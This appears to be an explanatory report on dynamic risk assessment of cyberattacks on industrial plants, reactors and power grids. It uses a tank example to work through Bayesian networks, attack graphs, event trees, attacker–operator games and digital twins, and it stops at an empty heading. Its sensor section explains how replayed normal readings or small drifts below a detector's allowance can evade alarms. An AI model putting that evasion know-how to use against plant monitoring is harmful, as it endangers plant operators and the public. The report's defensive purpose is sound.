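| 1 | Quiet | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 2 | Quiet | 0.0011% | 0.0001% |
| 24 | Quiet | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |
| 25 | Alarm | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 26 | Alarm | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 27 | Alarm | 0.9% | 45% |
| 28 | Quiet | 45% | 8% |

After a quiet day, the first alarm only brings the estimate back to its starting value, and the estimate reaches 45% only after three alarms in a row. The prediction step keeps the estimate from dropping towards zero. Without it, every quiet hour would divide the odds by ten, and after a day even a long run of alarms would barely raise the estimate.

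The low figure at hour 24 also depends on a weak assumption, that each quiet hour is a fresh 90% chance of catching an attacker. If an attacker used a method that the detector can't see, the quiet hours would continue and the estimated probability of an attack would keep falling. An analyst can fix this by adding a third state, "compromised by a method the detector misses", in which the detector behaves as it does in normal hours. Quiet hours then don't change the odds of that state against the normal state. But somebody has to choose a probability for the new state, and quiet hours can't help with that choice.

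### Hidden Markov models and attack graphs

The tank's hour-by-hour calculation is also a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states that can't be observed directly but produce observable signs. *A Three-Stage Dynamic Assessment Framework for Industrial Control System Security* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of this model to industrial plants. When a system has many parts, a hidden Markov model can need far more numbers than a dynamic Bayesian network because it treats each combination of the parts' conditions as a separate state. With 20 yes-or-no variables, it has about a million states, and the table of moves between them has about a trillion entries. A dynamic Bayesian network can describe the same system with at most 160 numbers if each variable has at most three direct causes.

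An attack graph describes the routes an attacker could take. Each node is a position the attacker might gain, such as control of a workstation, or an action, such as using a software flaw. Arrows show which positions make which actions possible. Programs such as MulVAL can generate the graph from a description of the network and a scan for known weaknesses. Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, set out the usual rules for the probability of reaching a node. An action that needs all of its preconditions has the probability

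P = p × P₁ × P₂ × …

and a position that the attacker can reach by any one of several routes has the probability

P = p × [1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …]

Here p is the node's own probability of success, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities of the nodes that lead to it. If two routes to the tank's controller succeed with probabilities of 50% and 20%, and p is 1, the second rule gives 60%.

The rules assume that the routes are independent, but in real networks they often share a first step. Suppose both routes need the same stolen password, an attacker has a 10% chance of having it, and both routes are certain to work with it. The second rule gives 19%, but the right answer is 10%. Matthews and colleagues note that the rules are only approximate in such cases and that exact methods must use joint probabilities.

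An attack graph built this way gives a probability before any alarms. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues, 2016) adds live evidence by attaching a sensor node to each attack step that a detector can see. Each node has its own rates of false and missed alarms. Until the detector raises an alert, the program sets the node to "no alert", so the absence of an alert counts as evidence here too. When an alert arrives, the program changes the node and recalculates the probability that an attacker has compromised each machine.

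Attack graphs are hard to convert into Bayesian networks because they almost always contain loops. A Bayesian network can't contain a loop of arrows, because the probability of each node in the loop would then depend on itself. In an office network, for example, an attacker might break into a workstation and use it to attack a web server, or break into the web server and use it to infect the workstation. A common remedy assumes that attackers never go back to a machine they already control, and deletes an arrow to break the loop. Matthews and colleagues show why this can mislead. If the analyst deletes the arrow from the server to the workstation, the model omits a real route for an attacker who starts at the server and hasn't yet reached the workstation.

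Aguessy and colleagues kept every route by recording the attacker's path in each node of the network. A controller reached through the office and the same controller reached through a vendor's connection are separate nodes. This makes the network grow rapidly. Ten machines that can all attack one another have nearly ten million possible paths that never visit a machine twice. The method then gives each machine the highest probability among its paths, which can understate the danger. If a machine has two independent routes that each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%, but the method gives 30%.

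Matthews and colleagues left the graph intact and dealt with loops by ending any line of calculation that returned to a node it had already visited. Their algorithm handled artificial graphs of 15,000 nodes, which they say is equivalent to at least 750 machines with five weaknesses each. However, it estimates a network's static risk and doesn't track an attack from hour to hour.

Dynamic Bayesian networks avoid loops by representing each machine's state separately at each time step. The workstation's state at noon can affect the server's state at one o'clock, and the server's state at noon can affect the workstation's state at one o'clock, because all the arrows point forward in time. Zikai Zhang (2025) took this approach in *Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System*, which covers the system that controls China's high-speed trains. Zhang added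 nodes from the previous time step to an attack graph so that risk accumulates. Frigault and colleagues had already used dynamic Bayesian networks to assess connected network services in 2008, according to *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (2025).

*A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) notes that analysts usually build these networks by hand, because the large datasets that automatic learning needs are often unavailable in cybersecurity. Two recent projects automate part of this work. In *Automatic Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems*, Bhosale (2026) generated a Bayesian network for a modular production system from engineering models of the plant, a stakeholder analysis and scans for weaknesses, but left real-time monitoring to later work.

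*SecuriDN* (Cerotti, Codetta Raiteri and colleagues, 2024) went further towards live use. The prototype lets an analyst draw the computers and connections of an electricity network, using a library in which each component already has its own attack graph. It merges the graphs and converts them into a dynamic Bayesian network, using estimates of how long each attack step takes. Before an attack, the analyst can compare the effects of different protections. During operation, the Bayesian network uses live evidence to recalculate the chance that an attacker has reached a target or will reach it later. The group tested the system with an emulated network and attacker.

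### Two worked systems: a reactor and a power grid

A network for the whole plant has to connect evidence about computers with evidence about equipment. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Multimodel-Based Incident Prediction and Risk Assessment in Dynamic Cybersecurity Protection* (2016) by joining three Bayesian networks. The attack network represents the steps an intruder might take. The function network represents what the control system has to do, such as keeping a pressure within limits. The incident network represents the accidents that can follow when functions fail.

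Statistics, expert opinion and scans for weaknesses fill the model's tables in advance. During operation, intrusion detectors supply evidence about attacks and anomaly detectors supply evidence about the process. The program calculates the probability of each incident and combines it with the size of the loss. Zhang and colleagues put all the consequences on one scale because several incidents can include the same damage, and adding up each incident's losses separately would count that damage more than once.

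In a simulation of a simplified chemical reactor, the model recalculated the risk "in a timely manner" as evidence arrived. A second simulation showed that it could also assess the risk from an unknown attack. This can work because of the model's three-part structure. An unfamiliar intrusion may leave the attack network almost unchanged, but if the intruder disturbs the reactor, the anomaly detectors supply evidence that a function has failed, and the probability of an accident still rises. The simulations show that the linked calculation runs and responds in a sensible direction, but they can't show whether real accidents would occur as often as the model predicts.

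Exact calculation can take a lot of computation in larger networks. Each variable may have only a few direct causes, but after several time steps nearly all the variables depend on each other, so an exact calculation has to store probabilities for a huge number of combinations. Cerotti, Savarro and colleagues (2025) measured the computation needed for power grids in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks for the Detection and Analysis of Cyber Attacks*. They built attack graphs from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and converted them into dynamic Bayesian networks. They then compared exact calculation with the Boyen–Koller algorithm, which sorts the variables into groups after each time step and treats the groups as if they were independent.

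| Method | Time per step | Memory | Error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.22 seconds | Several gigabytes | none |
| Boyen–Koller with chosen groups | 0.03 seconds | Tens of megabytes | Below 0.000125 |
| Boyen–Koller with every variable in its own group | 0.03 seconds | Tens of megabytes | Within 0.02 for the main target, without live evidence |

The time saved by the approximate method matters little for one hourly update, since the exact method takes only 0.22 seconds, but it matters for planning. Comparing 100 sets of protections over 1,000 time steps would take about six hours with the exact method and 50 minutes with the approximate one. The memory saved may matter more in a plant. The Siemens industrial gateway on which Alemayehu and colleagues ran their detector has two gigabytes of memory, too little for the exact calculation but ample for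 the approximate one.

The cost in accuracy depends on how probable the event is. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance between two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ over x of p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the exact probability of outcome x, q(x) is the approximate one, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the exact probability of a compromise is 50%, a divergence of 0.000125 means an error of less than one percentage point, and a divergence of 0.02 means an error of about ten points. If the exact probability is 1 in 10,000, the estimate can be 3.5 times the exact value at a divergence of 0.000125, and about 2% at a divergence of 0.02. The average error can therefore look tiny while the estimate for a rare event is badly wrong. A plant would need to compare the two methods on rare events before using the faster one.

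### What the calculation assumes

Every figure in this section depends on the graph being right. In the tank's graph, the controller can be compromised only if an intruder is on the plant network. Suppose an attacker takes control through a technician's infected laptop plugged directly into the controller. Alarms would then raise the probability of an intruder on the plant network, because the graph contains no other explanation, and the security team would search the wrong computers. Aguessy and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each machine a small chance of compromise by an unknown attack. The attacker's choices are uncertain too. *Inferring adversarial behaviour in cyber‐physical power systems using a Bayesian attack graph* warns that analysts' assumptions about adversaries can be wrong, and instead uses a Bayesian network to infer an intruder's movements from the evidence.

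The calculation also treats the probability tables as known. If the tank's starting probability were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, alarms from both detectors would put the probability of attack at 89% instead of 45%. If it were 1 in 100,000, they would put it at 7.5%. An analyst with no record of attacks on similar tanks could find any of these starting probabilities reasonable, and would need data from many more alarms to tell which is right. The tables also usually stay fixed from hour to hour, although attackers change their methods and plants change their equipment.

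Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the controller's state. If both of the tank's detectors read the same faulty level sensor, one fault can set off both alarms. If the second detector always copies the first, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of compromise stays at 0.9% instead of rising to 45%.

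## How does a cyberattack become physical harm in the model?

The risk of a spill depends on the probability that an attacker controls the tank's pump, how full the tank is when the attack begins, how soon the operator steps in, and whether the safety trip still works. The tank's Bayesian network replaced the last three factors with one entry, a 1% chance of overflow after a dangerous command, which left out the operator and the timing of events.

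### From a compromised controller to a spill

With 30 cubic metres free and a filling rate of 20 cubic metres per hour, the tank overflows after 1.5 hours. Assume that the attacker starts filling as soon as the controller is compromised. (In the Bayesian network only half of compromised controllers gave the order, which would halve the overflow figures that follow.)

Suppose also that the operator's response time is exponential with a mean of one hour. In an exponential distribution, the chance of a response in the next minute is the same however long the operator has already taken. The probability that the response time T exceeds t hours, when the mean is m hours, is

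P(T > t) = e^(−t/m)

With t = 1.5 and m = 1, this gives 22%. In those cases only the safety trip can prevent an overflow. The trip fails on 1 demand in 100, so if the attack doesn't affect it, 0.22% of compromises lead to an overflow.

The risk depends on the shape of the response-time distribution as well as its mean. If every response took exactly one hour, all of them would come in time to prevent an overflow. The risk also depends on the starting level. A tank with only 10 cubic metres free would overflow in half an hour, and 61% of responses would come too late.

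The result changes most when the attacker can also disable the trip. Suppose this happens in 1 case in 10. The trip then fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9%, and an overflow follows a compromise in 2.4% of cases, eleven times as often as when the attacker cannot reach the trip. About 92% of those overflows come from sabotage of the trip, and the rest from ordinary failure. Cutting the trip's probability of ordinary failure to a tenth would lower the 2.4% only to about 2.3%, whereas isolating the trip from the attacker would bring it back to 0.22%.

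Even 2.4% assumes that sabotage of the trip and a slow operator are unrelated. An intruder skilled enough to disable the trip might also freeze the operator's screen. If nobody responds in time whenever the trip is disabled, the figure rises to 10.2% with the same protections in place.

### Event trees

Nuclear engineers organise calculations like this one in an event tree. The tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each protection according to whether it succeeds or fails. Each path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. The tank's tree, with the trip disabled in 1 case in 10, has four paths.

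| Path after the attacker starts filling | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator responds in time | 0.777 | 77.7% |
| Operator late, trip works | 0.223 × 0.9 × 0.99 | 19.9% |
| Operator late, trip fails by chance | 0.223 × 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Operator late, attacker has disabled the trip | 0.223 × 0.1 | 2.2% |

The probabilities at the branches often come from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure, such as "no cooling water", to the combinations of broken components that would cause it. *Support for Reactor Operators in Case of Cyber-Security Threats* (Smidts, Ray and colleagues, 2019) uses both kinds of tree for a nuclear plant's feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators that cool the reactor. If an attack makes that system fail and the reactor shuts down as designed, a backup supply works with probability 0.9999, which leaves a 1 in 10,000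 chance of core damage. The backup's probability comes from an earlier US reactor study, WASH-1400, which put its chance of failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The estimate of core damage could therefore be ten times too high or too low, even before considering the attacker.

An event tree can include a cyberattack as a cause of failure, but it models the rest of the attack poorly. Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts (2022), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Cyber Security Risk Analysis in Nuclear Reactors*, give several reasons. A component's failure rate can depend on temperature or pressure, which change during the accident. Operators behave differently under stress, which depends on what the plant is doing. The attacker and the operator also react to each other, but an event tree fixes the order of events in advance.

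The tank example has the same weakness. Its tree uses 22% as an input, which someone had to calculate from the volume, the filling rate and the timing. If the attacker filled the tank more slowly, paused, or began when it was nearly full, someone would have to recalculate that number outside the tree.

### Simulating the plant instead

Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment (DPRA) calculates numbers like the 22% from its physical model of the plant. In the version that Vaddi and colleagues use, the plant follows the equation

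dx/dt = fᵢ(x, t)

where x is the list of physical quantities, such as pressures, flows and levels, and i is the list of component conditions. A digital component can be normal, failed or compromised, and a mechanical valve can only be normal or failed. Each combination has its own equations fᵢ. In the tank, the free volume shrinks by 20 cubic metres an hour while the compromised controller runs the pump, and stays constant once somebody stops it. Attackers and operators can't change x directly. They can change only the condition of a component, and the physics does the rest.

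The simulator follows these equations until something happens. The probability that no component changes condition, and nobody takes a new action, between times t₀ and t is

exp(−∫ λ(x(s)) ds), with the integral running from t₀ to t

Here λ is the combined rate of random failures and of new actions by the attacker or operator. The tank calculation is the simplest case, with λ fixed at one response per hour, and the formula gives e^(−1.5), the same 22%. But λ can also depend on the physical state. Suppose a high-level alarm sounds after one hour, when 10 cubic metres of space remain, and the operator then responds at a rate of four per hour. The integral becomes 1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the chance of a late response drops to 5%. If an attacker silences the alarm, the chance returns to 22%.

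For a plant with many components, a program has to explore the possible sequences one by one, which it can do in two ways. The first is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random numbers. For the tank, the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the response time to −ln(u) hours. A draw of 0.6 gives 31 minutes, which is in time. A draw of 0.15 gives 1.9 hours, which is too late, so the program draws again to decide whether the trip works. It then starts a new run.

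The other way is a dynamic event tree, which splits the simulation into branches and follows each one. The program might divide the operator's response time into the first, second and third half-hours and "later", with probabilities of 39%, 24%, 14% and 22%, and continue the physical simulation separately from each. Unlike an ordinary event tree, a dynamic one lets the simulation determine when branches occur.

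A tree with 20 yes-or-no splits has about a million sequences, so programs prune it by dropping branches that are very improbable or have already reached a safe state. A careless rule can drop branches that lead to damage. If the tank's program dropped every branch with a probability below 1%, it would lose the 0.22% branch in which the tank overflows. An analyst can guard against this by adding up the probabilities of all the dropped branches, because the true probability of damage can exceed the calculated one by at most that total.

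Monte Carlo simulation has a similar difficulty with rare events. With a 0.22% chance of overflow, 10,000 runs would produce only about 22 overflows, and estimating the probability to within about 10% would take about 45,000 runs. If each run started with a healthy controller that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised, the number would rise to about 450 million. Analysts avoid this by starting every run with the controller already compromised and multiplying the result by the probability of compromise.

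They can save more with importance sampling, which makes the rare event common in the simulation and then corrects for it. If the trip fails in half of the runs instead of 1 in 100, and each resulting overflow counts as one fiftieth of an overflow, about 800 runs give the same accuracy as 45,000. Power engineers use the technique for ordinary faults. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) combines it with a simplified model of grid physics and applies it to a model of the Israeli grid with 32 junctions and 11 generators. For larger grids, *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, 2025) proposes statistical rules for how many ordinary and how many weighted runs are needed to reach a target accuracy.

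The last step is to add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in damage, which gives the total probability of damage. Because the program simulates the physics of each sequence, it can also combine the severity of their damage. In the simulation, the operator takes an average of one more hour to stop the pump after the tank overflows, so the mean spill is 20 cubic metres. The chance that a compromise leads to a spill of more than 40 cubic metres is 0.22% × e^(−2), or 0.03%. Repeating this calculation for other spill sizes gives Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve for the tank.

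### Adding an attacker who reacts

Unlike a failing pipe, an attacker watches what the operator does and responds. Nuclear engineers at Ohio State University account for this in their risk models by treating an attack as a game between attacker and operator. Smidts and colleagues studied a feedwater control system with sensors, a main computer and a backup computer. The operator can ignore the sensors and use an approximate mathematical model of the plant, switch to the backup computer, take manual control or do nothing. The attacker can compromise the sensors or either computer, or do nothing.

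The components' conditions could combine in 512 ways. By starting from normal operation and following every possible pair of moves, the team found that only 16 combinations mattered. Each attack succeeds half the time, each move by the operator always succeeds, and core damage costs the operator $100 million and earns the attacker the same amount. Each player tries to maximise the expected sum

r₀ + 0.7 r₁ + 0.7² r₂ + …

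where r₀ is the reward in the current stage of the game, r₁ the reward in the next, and so on. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

The expected loss is highest when the sensors and the backup computer are both compromised and in use. In that state, the expected loss in the current stage is 0.0001 × $100 million = $10,000. The operator can replace only one of them per stage, so the next stage begins with the other still compromised, and the expected loss from there is $19,332. Multiplying this by 0.7 and adding the $10,000 gives about $23,500, compared with $8,425 from normal operation.

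In normal operation, the operator's equilibrium strategy is to switch to the approximate model 58% of the time and to the backup computer 42% of the time. The operator varies the defence because the attacker could otherwise pick a target to suit it. When both the sensors and the main computer are compromised, the operator should always choose the approximate model, because switching computers would only expose the backup to attack in the next stage.

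These recommendations depend on figures that the team chose for illustration. Each attempt costs the attacker a tenth of a cent, which is meant to represent the risk of exposure, so that risk barely affects the attacker's choices. The method also assumes that both players know the whole game. Smidts and colleagues acknowledge that more than one equilibrium may exist, and the operator and the attacker could then follow strategies from different equilibria.

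A second version replaced the equal stages with continuous time and ended the game after 24 hours. It calculates the probability of reaching a dangerous state by any given hour and updates it as the attack proceeds. The equilibrium strategy produced a lower risk than a fixed set of response rules resembling current practice in nuclear plants. The team compared the two in the same model it had used to derive the strategy, so the result can't show which would do better against a real intruder, who may not behave as the equilibrium assumes.

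Both versions took the chance of core damage from ordinary event trees. Vaddi and colleagues designed a way to put the game inside a DPRA. Until an attack is detected, the simulated operator follows the plant's normal procedures, so the simulation can include an operator who mistakes an attack for an equipment fault. After detection, the program switches to the game. At each decision, it runs a second simulation ahead of the first, tries every pair of attacker and operator moves, and sets the rewards from the physical outcomes.

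This removes the need to guess the rewards but requires much more computation. If each side has four possible moves, looking one move ahead takes 16 simulations and looking two moves ahead takes 256. The design also assumed that operators make no errors and that components change condition instantly. *Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment and game theory for cyber security risk analysis* (2026) then applied the approach to the steam side of a pressurised water reactor, using a reduced-order model, which simplifies the physics to run faster.

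Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Cyber Attack Response in Nuclear Power Plants* that solving such a game by planning also requires an explicit model of each player. Their alternative is software that learns a response by trial and error. With either method, the risk estimate depends on assumptions about the attacker's goals as well as on the plant's physics.

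### The electric grid and other nuclear studies

The same group and Idaho National Laboratory applied DPRA to electricity transmission in *Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment for cyber security risk analysis* (Zhao, Adina and colleagues, 2020). They simulated a modified version of the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network that behaves like part of a North American grid. A bus is a junction where lines, generators and loads meet. They varied what the attacker did, what the operator did and which equipment failed, then estimated risk from the resulting sequences.

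Diao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment for electric grid cybersecurity*, developed this into a way of deciding where to spend a security budget. They ran Monte Carlo simulations of each attack scenario, including cases in which equipment happened to fail during the attack or the operator reacted wrongly, and compared different allocations of security resources on the 14-bus system. The method relies less on expert judgement than the usual workshop does because the simulation calculates the consequences, but the ranking of the allocations still depends on how the simulated attackers and operators behave. A later version, *A Modular Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Framework for Electric Grid Cybersecurity* (Diao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), separates the attacker, the operator and the protection equipment into modules that connect to established grid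 simulators, so that an analyst can rearrange them for another network.

A real grid is far larger than 14 junctions. Grid planners usually test what happens when one or two components fail, but an attacker may hit several at once, especially if many sites use the same vulnerable device. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures, about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. Idaho National Laboratory's *Risk and Resilience Assessment of Cyberattacks on Electric Grids*, which describes the project behind this work, warns that attack combinations can overwhelm detailed failure models. It says more computing power is necessary but not sufficient, and calls for analysts to reserve the most detailed physics models for the most important equipment.

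One way to limit the number of scenarios is to use ADAPT, Sandia National Laboratories' program for building dynamic event trees. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Nuclear Cybersecurity*, Palmer, Bobba and Jang outline a project at Oregon State University to connect ADAPT to an attack graph and to RELAP5, a widely used simulator of reactor cooling. The program generates routes through the plant's network, prunes them, combines the rest with equipment failures and ranks the plant's components by how critical they are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's grant for the work ran from November 2020 to November 2023, according to the commission's own *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Nuclear Cybersecurity*. Sandia researchers have also tried a game with only three states: normal, hacked and hazard. Even for that game, Maccarone, James and colleagues (2020) list keeping the number of states manageable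 as a challenge.

In an Idaho study, *Dynamic event tree analysis of a severe accident sequence*, Glingler, Alfonsi and colleagues (2023) simulated a cyberattack on a boiling water reactor to find how much time it leaves for recovery. The reactor is in hot shutdown, when the nuclear reaction has stopped but the fuel still needs cooling. The attacker alters the instrument readings, the cooling systems stop and the water level falls below the top of the core. The team used the simulated sequences to draw a boundary that links the time of the attack to the latest time at which recovery can still save the core.

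The tank also has a boundary of this kind, the free volume divided by 20, which gives the hours left before a spill. A reactor's boundary has no such formula, and an analyst can find it only by running many simulations.

Idaho's EMRALD program applies similar methods to armed attacks. *A Dynamic Risk Framework for the Physical Security of Nuclear Power Plants* simulates assaults on a hypothetical plant and uses the results to model what the operators can still do to prevent core damage. With this analysis, the plant can adjust its number of guards without losing protection.

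### Digital twins

A simulator can describe a typical plant, but live risk analysis requires data on a particular plant's current condition. A digital twin is a simulation of one plant that is updated with live data from it. *NICSim* (2022), from the University of New Mexico, connects a physics model of a reactor to emulated controllers so that researchers can test cyberattacks without a reactor. It is a simulator rather than a digital twin because it does not track an actual plant.

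A digital twin gives a risk model the starting point for simulating the next few hours, such as the current free volume in the tank. It also supplies evidence, because a difference between the twin's prediction and the plant's behaviour may mean that something is wrong.

The event classifier that Smidts and colleagues built for the feedwater system works on the second principle. Its models predict the output of every component, including the controllers. For these, the team installed duplicates that run identical software. A program compares the predicted and measured outputs and labels each component normal, failed or compromised. A dynamic Bayesian network with 59 variables then uses the labels to distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault.

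The team tested the classifier on control hardware connected to a full nuclear plant simulator, using 19 attacks and 7 faults that they designed. They tuned the network by hand on 11 of these events. It correctly distinguished attacks from faults in all 15 of the others and identified the right component in 14. This is a good result for a small test, but 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with an error rate of up to 18%, and the same team designed both the tuning and test events. The classifier also depends on separate data-collection equipment, which the team assumed no attacker could reach. In a plant without such equipment, the digital twin could receive falsified data.

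Keeping a twin accurate takes continual work. Each software update to a controller in the plant needs a matching update to its duplicate. Somebody also has to adjust the equations as pumps wear, pipes foul and valves stick.

A small error can grow quickly. Suppose that the tank's twin overestimates a steady inflow of 20 cubic metres per hour by 2%. It gains 0.4 cubic metres of error every hour, or nearly 10 in a day, a third of the tank's free volume. The usual remedy is to move the twin's estimate part of the way towards the sensor reading at each step:

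new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

If the twin makes one correction an hour, its error settles at 3.6 cubic metres when K is 0.1 and at 0.4 cubic metres when K is 0.5. But a larger K also makes the twin follow false readings more closely, so reducing the twin's own error this way helps an attacker who controls the sensor.

### What runs live, and what runs in advance

A full DPRA usually takes too long to run if it starts only when an alarm sounds. If one run of a detailed plant simulator takes a minute, 45,000 runs take 31 days on one processor. The 800 weighted runs take 13 hours, but the tank overflows after 1.5 hours. A hundred processors would finish the weighted runs in eight minutes, but a DPRA of a real plant would have to cover many more attacks and protections than one of the tank.

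| Method | When it can run | What it gives a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | Live, in a fraction of a second | Chance of harm, if the branch probabilities are current |
| Monte Carlo DPRA or dynamic event tree | Mostly in advance | Tables of the chance of harm from each plant state |
| Attacker–operator game | Solved in advance | Recommended response for each state |
| Digital twin | Live | Current plant state and mismatches |
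| Dynamic Bayesian network | Live | Probability of compromise |

Ohio State University's *DPRA*, a page offering the group's software for licensing, advertises real-time simulation of attacks and continuous monitoring of physical and digital states. In the design that Vaddi and colleagues published, however, the monitored states come from a simulated plant, so the program keeps pace with its own simulation but not necessarily with a working reactor.

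Slow methods can still support a live model if they are run beforehand. An analyst runs the simulation from many starting states and stores the chance of harm for each, and the live system looks up the value for its current state. A small table is enough for the tank. Sabot and colleagues prepare their grid analysis in a similar way, building a database of likely operating conditions from weather data, a market model and a model of operators' preventive actions.

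| Free volume at the start | Time to overflow | Late responses | Overflow if the trip is independent | Overflow if the attacker disables the trip in 1 case in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cubic metres | 0.5 hours | 61% | 0.61% | 6.6% |
| 30 cubic metres | 1.5 hours | 22% | 0.22% | 2.4% |
| 60 cubic metres | 3 hours | 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The live calculation is then one multiplication. After three hours of alarms, the dynamic Bayesian network estimated a 45% probability of compromise. With 30 cubic metres free and an independent trip, the chance of an overflow is 45% × 0.22%, or 0.1%. With 10 cubic metres free and a trip that the attacker might reach, the chance is 3%, thirty times higher, even though the alarms and the probability of compromise are the same.

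This also suggests that an operator can reduce the risk during a suspected attack simply by lowering the water level, which moves the tank to a safer row. The operator does not need to know whether the attack is real.

The Ohio State game fits the same arrangement. The team can prepare the game's solution for the 16 states in advance as a table, and the live classifier estimates which state the plant is in. But the game assumes the current state is known, while the classifier gives only probabilities. If the classifier is 60% sure that the sensors are compromised and 40% sure that the main computer is, the table gives two different answers.

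Simulations run in advance can also improve the live detectors. *Simulation of Multi-Stage Attack and Defense Mechanisms in Smart Grids* (2024) describes a simulated power grid and its communications, in which attackers work through several stages while a defender responds. The simulation is meant to generate attack data for training detectors, because grid operators seldom release records of real attacks.

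Stored results become outdated when the plant changes. If the owner fits a pump that delivers 30 cubic metres per hour, the tank with 30 cubic metres free overflows in one hour instead of 1.5, and late responses rise from 22% to 37%. The live model would keep multiplying by 22% until someone reran the simulations. It would also have no row for an attack that nobody had simulated, such as one that drains the tank.

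## What if the sensors are wrong?

The tank's live risk figure depends on the detectors' alarms, which set the probability that an attacker has compromised the controller, and on the level reading, which gives the free volume. Both arrive over a network that the attacker may control.

Suppose an intruder replaces the level readings with ones from a quiet day and starts the pump the next day. The detectors raise no alarm because the false readings look normal. After 24 hours without an alarm, the dynamic Bayesian network puts the probability of compromise at 1 in 10 million. With 30 cubic metres apparently free, the estimated chance of an overflow is about 1 in 4.5 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on false readings, so the estimated risk is very low even though the tank is filling.

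Ordinary faults also cause errors in the model. Sensors drop readings, drift from the true value, or fail together because they share a cable. A risk model has to allow for these faults before anyone can use it to judge whether a reading is deliberately false.

### Missing readings

A sensor or detector can stop reporting because a cable breaks, a radio link drops out or somebody blocks its messages. Many programs then skip the missing hour or reuse the last value. The attack model by Aguessy and colleagues sets every detector to "no alert" until an alert arrives, so a detector that has stopped reporting looks the same as one that has detected nothing.

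The safer approach is to treat silence as a third possible observation, next to "alarm" and "no alarm", with its own probabilities. Suppose a tank detector sends nothing in 1% of normal hours and in 20% of compromised hours, because some intruders disable the monitoring. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 20, and one silent hour raises the probability of compromise from 0.01% to 0.2%. A program that recorded the hour as "no alarm" would instead lower the probability to 0.001%. Ignoring the hour is correct only if silence is equally likely whether or not the system is compromised.

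A broken cable stays broken, so ten silent hours are mostly one piece of evidence, and multiplying by 20 every hour would be a serious error. If a detector sends a message only when it raises an alarm, operators can't tell a failed detector from one that has found nothing. Engineers therefore have such devices send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that they are running.

Late data cause a less obvious problem. In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) trained a digital twin on the normal operation of three systems: SWaT, a water treatment testbed; HAI, an industrial control testbed; and BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network. Their detector raises an alarm when the twin's predictions keep differing from the sensor readings. They then degraded the twin's input, for example by delivering data ten time steps late, and reran the detector without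 retraining it.

| System | Attacks found, good data | Attacks found, late data | False-alarm rate, good data | False-alarm rate, late data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 1.38% | 1.65% |
| HAI | 48 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0.48% | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50% | 1.67% |

Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that a degraded twin can make attacks easier to see. Part of the gain may come simply from the detector raising more alarms of every kind, including during attacks. With only five attacks in BATADAL, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

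The increase in false alarms matters more to a risk model. On HAI the rate more than tripled, so an alarm based on late data provides less than a third as much evidence of an attack as one based on good data. A model that kept using the original rate would give every alarm too much weight until the delay ended.

### Noise and drift

Noise is random scatter around the true value, and averaging reduces it. If the tank's level readings typically scatter by 0.5 cubic metres and the errors are independent, the average of 100 readings scatters by 0.05.

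Drift is an error that grows in one direction, for example as dirt builds up on a sensor, and averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose the level sensor has drifted and now reads 10 cubic metres too low. The model shows 30 cubic metres free when only 20 remain. The tank would then overflow after one hour instead of 1.5, and 37% of operator responses would come too late instead of 22%.

Fixed limits on single readings are poor at detecting drift. Holmes, Moshin and colleagues (2026) point out in *HySecTwin* that a slowly drifting false signal may never clearly break any one rule. They added fuzzy rules, which combine several weak signs into a degree of suspicion, and detected threats up to 21.5% faster on a laboratory testbed than with fixed rules alone.

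Another method is to accumulate small errors. Kampourakis and colleagues use a cumulative sum, which in its one-sided form is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the latest deviation, measured in standard deviations (the typical size of the random scatter), and k is an allowance for normal variation. An alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a steady error of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 at each reading and triggers the alarm after about 11 readings. A rule that checks only for single readings more than three standard deviations too high would take about 44 readings on average. An attacker who keeps the false signal's error below k can still avoid the alarm, so k also determines how large an error can go undetected.

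### One fault, two alarms

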